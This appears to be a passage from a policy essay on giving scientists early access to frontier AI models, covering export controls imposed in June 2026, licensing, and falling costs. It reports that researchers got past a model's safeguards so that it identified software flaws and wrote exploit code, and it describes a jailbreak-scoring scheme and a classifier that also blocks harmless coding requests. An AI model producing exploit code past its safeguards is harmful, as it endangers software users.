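Trusted access is the simplest method because a developer can choose its customers. OpenAI used it to give biologists GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists and security teams. These schemes have lasted for months, probably because they withhold only a few abilities that most customers don't need. Withholding a whole model loses a developer much more business, as Anthropic found when it held back the first Claude and OpenAI took the consumer market.

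Developers could avoid that cost if they all agreed to wait. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 managed to agree, but they had no sales to lose. An agreement among AI companies to keep a product from the public might also break competition law, since it would look much like a cartel.

Companies have found it easier to cooperate on safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to score jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what someone could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could discover it. A shared score could help developers decide when a model is ready for general release, but it wouldn't oblige any of them to serve scientists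 first.

### Governments as buyers and suppliers

A government could use its purchases to put scientists first, but it would have to buy exclusive early access. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The public could already use o1, the first model in that series, so the scientists gained a secure place to work but no head start. Exclusive access would be expensive because the developer would want compensation for lost sales. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about procurement, and it mainly changed which company's models the armed forces used.

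Public computing power gives scientists more independence. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 AI chips for researchers. But xAI had started a cluster of about 100,000 chips the year before. Scientists can build good narrow tools on a machine like Isambard-AI, but they are unlikely to build a general model that beats the companies' best.

### The export controls of June 2026

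Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. This is why a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found they could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned to export controls.

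His letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

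Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It thought that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

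Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government had withdrawn a model for something people could do with a Chinese one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

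The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign staff use it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

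The approved organisations therefore went without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

This is the clearest case so far of a government deciding who may use a general model. It acted within days and without a new law. But export controls are a poor way to put science first, because they restrict access by nationality. Research teams are often international, and a German chemist in Boston would lose access while an American with no scientific purpose could legally keep it.

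The episode also did diplomatic damage. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undermined the administration's aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI, when many of them already wanted their own. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach "volatile". A laboratory planning a year of experiments around a model would need a much more predictable policy.

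### Approval without a licensing law

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had already set up voluntary testing and barred mandatory licences for releasing AI models. By then, all five major American developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

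When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request later that month, it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios. The Commerce Department ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) then reported that the company had approval for a general release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

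Anthropic's experience makes that hard to accept at face value. Other developers will have noticed that it refused to pause a release and that, within days, the government made it impossible to sell the models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House again said participation was voluntary.

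Officials could use this system to put science first by adding universities to the lists. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that under the June order, the government can get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners and help choose those partners. But the process is meant for models with advanced hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. It is therefore likely to favour security agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure.

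Outsiders can't check whether it does. The government had still not published its framework when Conner wrote in October. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on it, and that smaller developers fear rules that favour the largest ones.

There is also political pressure against delaying public access. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access would weaken the United States in its race with other countries, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Any administration that made the public wait a year would hear that argument whenever a Chinese company released a model.

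### How long would a head start last?

American officials have little power over foreign developers, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the strongest models. In June, Anthropic forecast a similar lag for its Mythos class.

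Putting science first might lengthen that lag. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's answers, which would be harder if only vetted scientists could use the stronger model. But these developers could still learn a good deal from the scientists' published results.

Prices fall even while a model is restricted, because developers find cheaper ways to reach the same level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate,

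**price after *t* years = starting price ÷ 13<sup>*t*</sup>**

After six months, *t* is 0.5. The square root of 13 is about 3.6, so the same score is about 3.6 times cheaper by the end of a six-month head start.

Prices fall even faster when a score is new. Roodman and Bye put the early rate at 66% a quarter, which would make the score almost nine times cheaper after six months. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors reach it too.

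The table applies both rates to a job that initially costs $100,000, roughly what it cost when Anthropic's model attacked the HAWK signature scheme.

| Length of head start | Cost at the average rate | Cost at the early rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | $91,000 | $86,000 |
| 9 weeks, as with the Mythos class | $64,000 | $47,000 |
| 6 months | $28,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 year | $7,700 | Lower still |

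These figures are only a guide. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and a long project like the HAWK attack may not get cheaper as quickly as answering an exam question. Prices might also fall more slowly if scientists were the only customers, since developers would have less reason to undercut one another.

The fall in price works against putting science first in two ways. By the time the public gets the ability, many more people can afford to use it heavily, including people who want to misuse it. Scientists also do their work when it is most expensive. A laboratory with a fixed budget could run 3.6 times as many jobs by waiting six months, so early access is worth paying for only if the work is urgent or the laboratory would otherwise lose a discovery to someone else.

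### What could people do with six months?

Six months is long enough for a lot of software work. Anthropic's work on Fable 5's safeguards and the repair of PHP in 2026 each took less than three months. Researchers could also give a new model long research tasks and check the results properly, which might reveal kinds of misalignment that short tests miss.

The head start is much too short to develop a new vaccine or pass most legislation. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A biosecurity programme would therefore have to begin before the model existed, and could use the head start only to finish its preparations.

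A delay also doesn't guarantee that anyone will prepare. During the June episode, an official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. The controls ended 18 days later. Anthropic described its new classifier in detail, but officials did not publish a comparable account of what they had strengthened. A science-first policy would be easier to defend if it listed the work to finish before general release and named who was responsible for it.

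### Who would pay?

Commercial developers sell to the whole economy because that is where most of the money is. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work of every kind, and much less from automating research. The United States spends roughly 3.5% of its GDP on research and development, while about 60% goes to labour. Erdil and Barnett also thought that AI able to do everything a researcher does would be able to do most other jobs, so any period when only science could use it would be short.

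If this argument is right, a company that served only scientists would give up most of its possible income and soon fall behind rivals that also served other customers. Investors' preference for general models and Anthropic's reliance on business customers both fit the argument.

Their argument doesn't rule out public funding, because a government can pay for useful work that earns little profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. A malaria vaccine, for example, could be worth a great deal to the people it protects but earn its developer little.

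The larger problem is cost. CERN, the model for Hassabis's plan, costs its members roughly $1.5 billion a year, while OpenAI spent about 11 times as much on computing alone in 2025. Several rich countries could together afford spending on OpenAI's scale, but they would have to keep increasing the budget to keep up with the companies. Public money would go much further on narrow tools, datasets and laboratory experiments. It could also pay for scientists to use commercial models. Vetted scientists pay at least $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, the same as Anthropic charges the public for Fable 5.2.

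Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, relies on patient investors instead of sales. When Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would become clear. He also argued that testing a new idea takes far less computing power than building the largest model. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the neural network boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips.

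Investors have been willing to fund this plan, presumably because they expect a very valuable product in the end. Outside scientists get nothing in the meantime, so the plan amounts to internal deployment for as long as the money lasts. Sutskever told Patel that any plan, including this one, would involve gradual release, and that developers differ over what to release first.

### If organisations set the pace

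In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. Two of them made a related case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. All three also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more effort to go into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They see making models safe or keeping them from people as only part of the answer.

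In Kapoor and colleagues' view, deployment order matters less for the benefits of AI. Suppose chemists get a new model six months before the public and find a promising drug sooner. Patients may still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to argue that people should ask how to speed up drug testing, and faster testing would help patients no matter who got the model first.

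When the risk is misuse, putting science first can matter more if organisations are slow to adopt AI. Attackers can act while a hospital is still approving a budget or training its staff, so the hospital needs a longer head start than a software company does. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake.

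The organisations that need the longest head start are the least likely to get one that is long enough. If a hospital takes two years to replace its old software, rival and open-weight models will probably have caught up with the withheld model well before it finishes. Paying for the replacement now would probably protect its patients better than delaying the model's public release by another few months.
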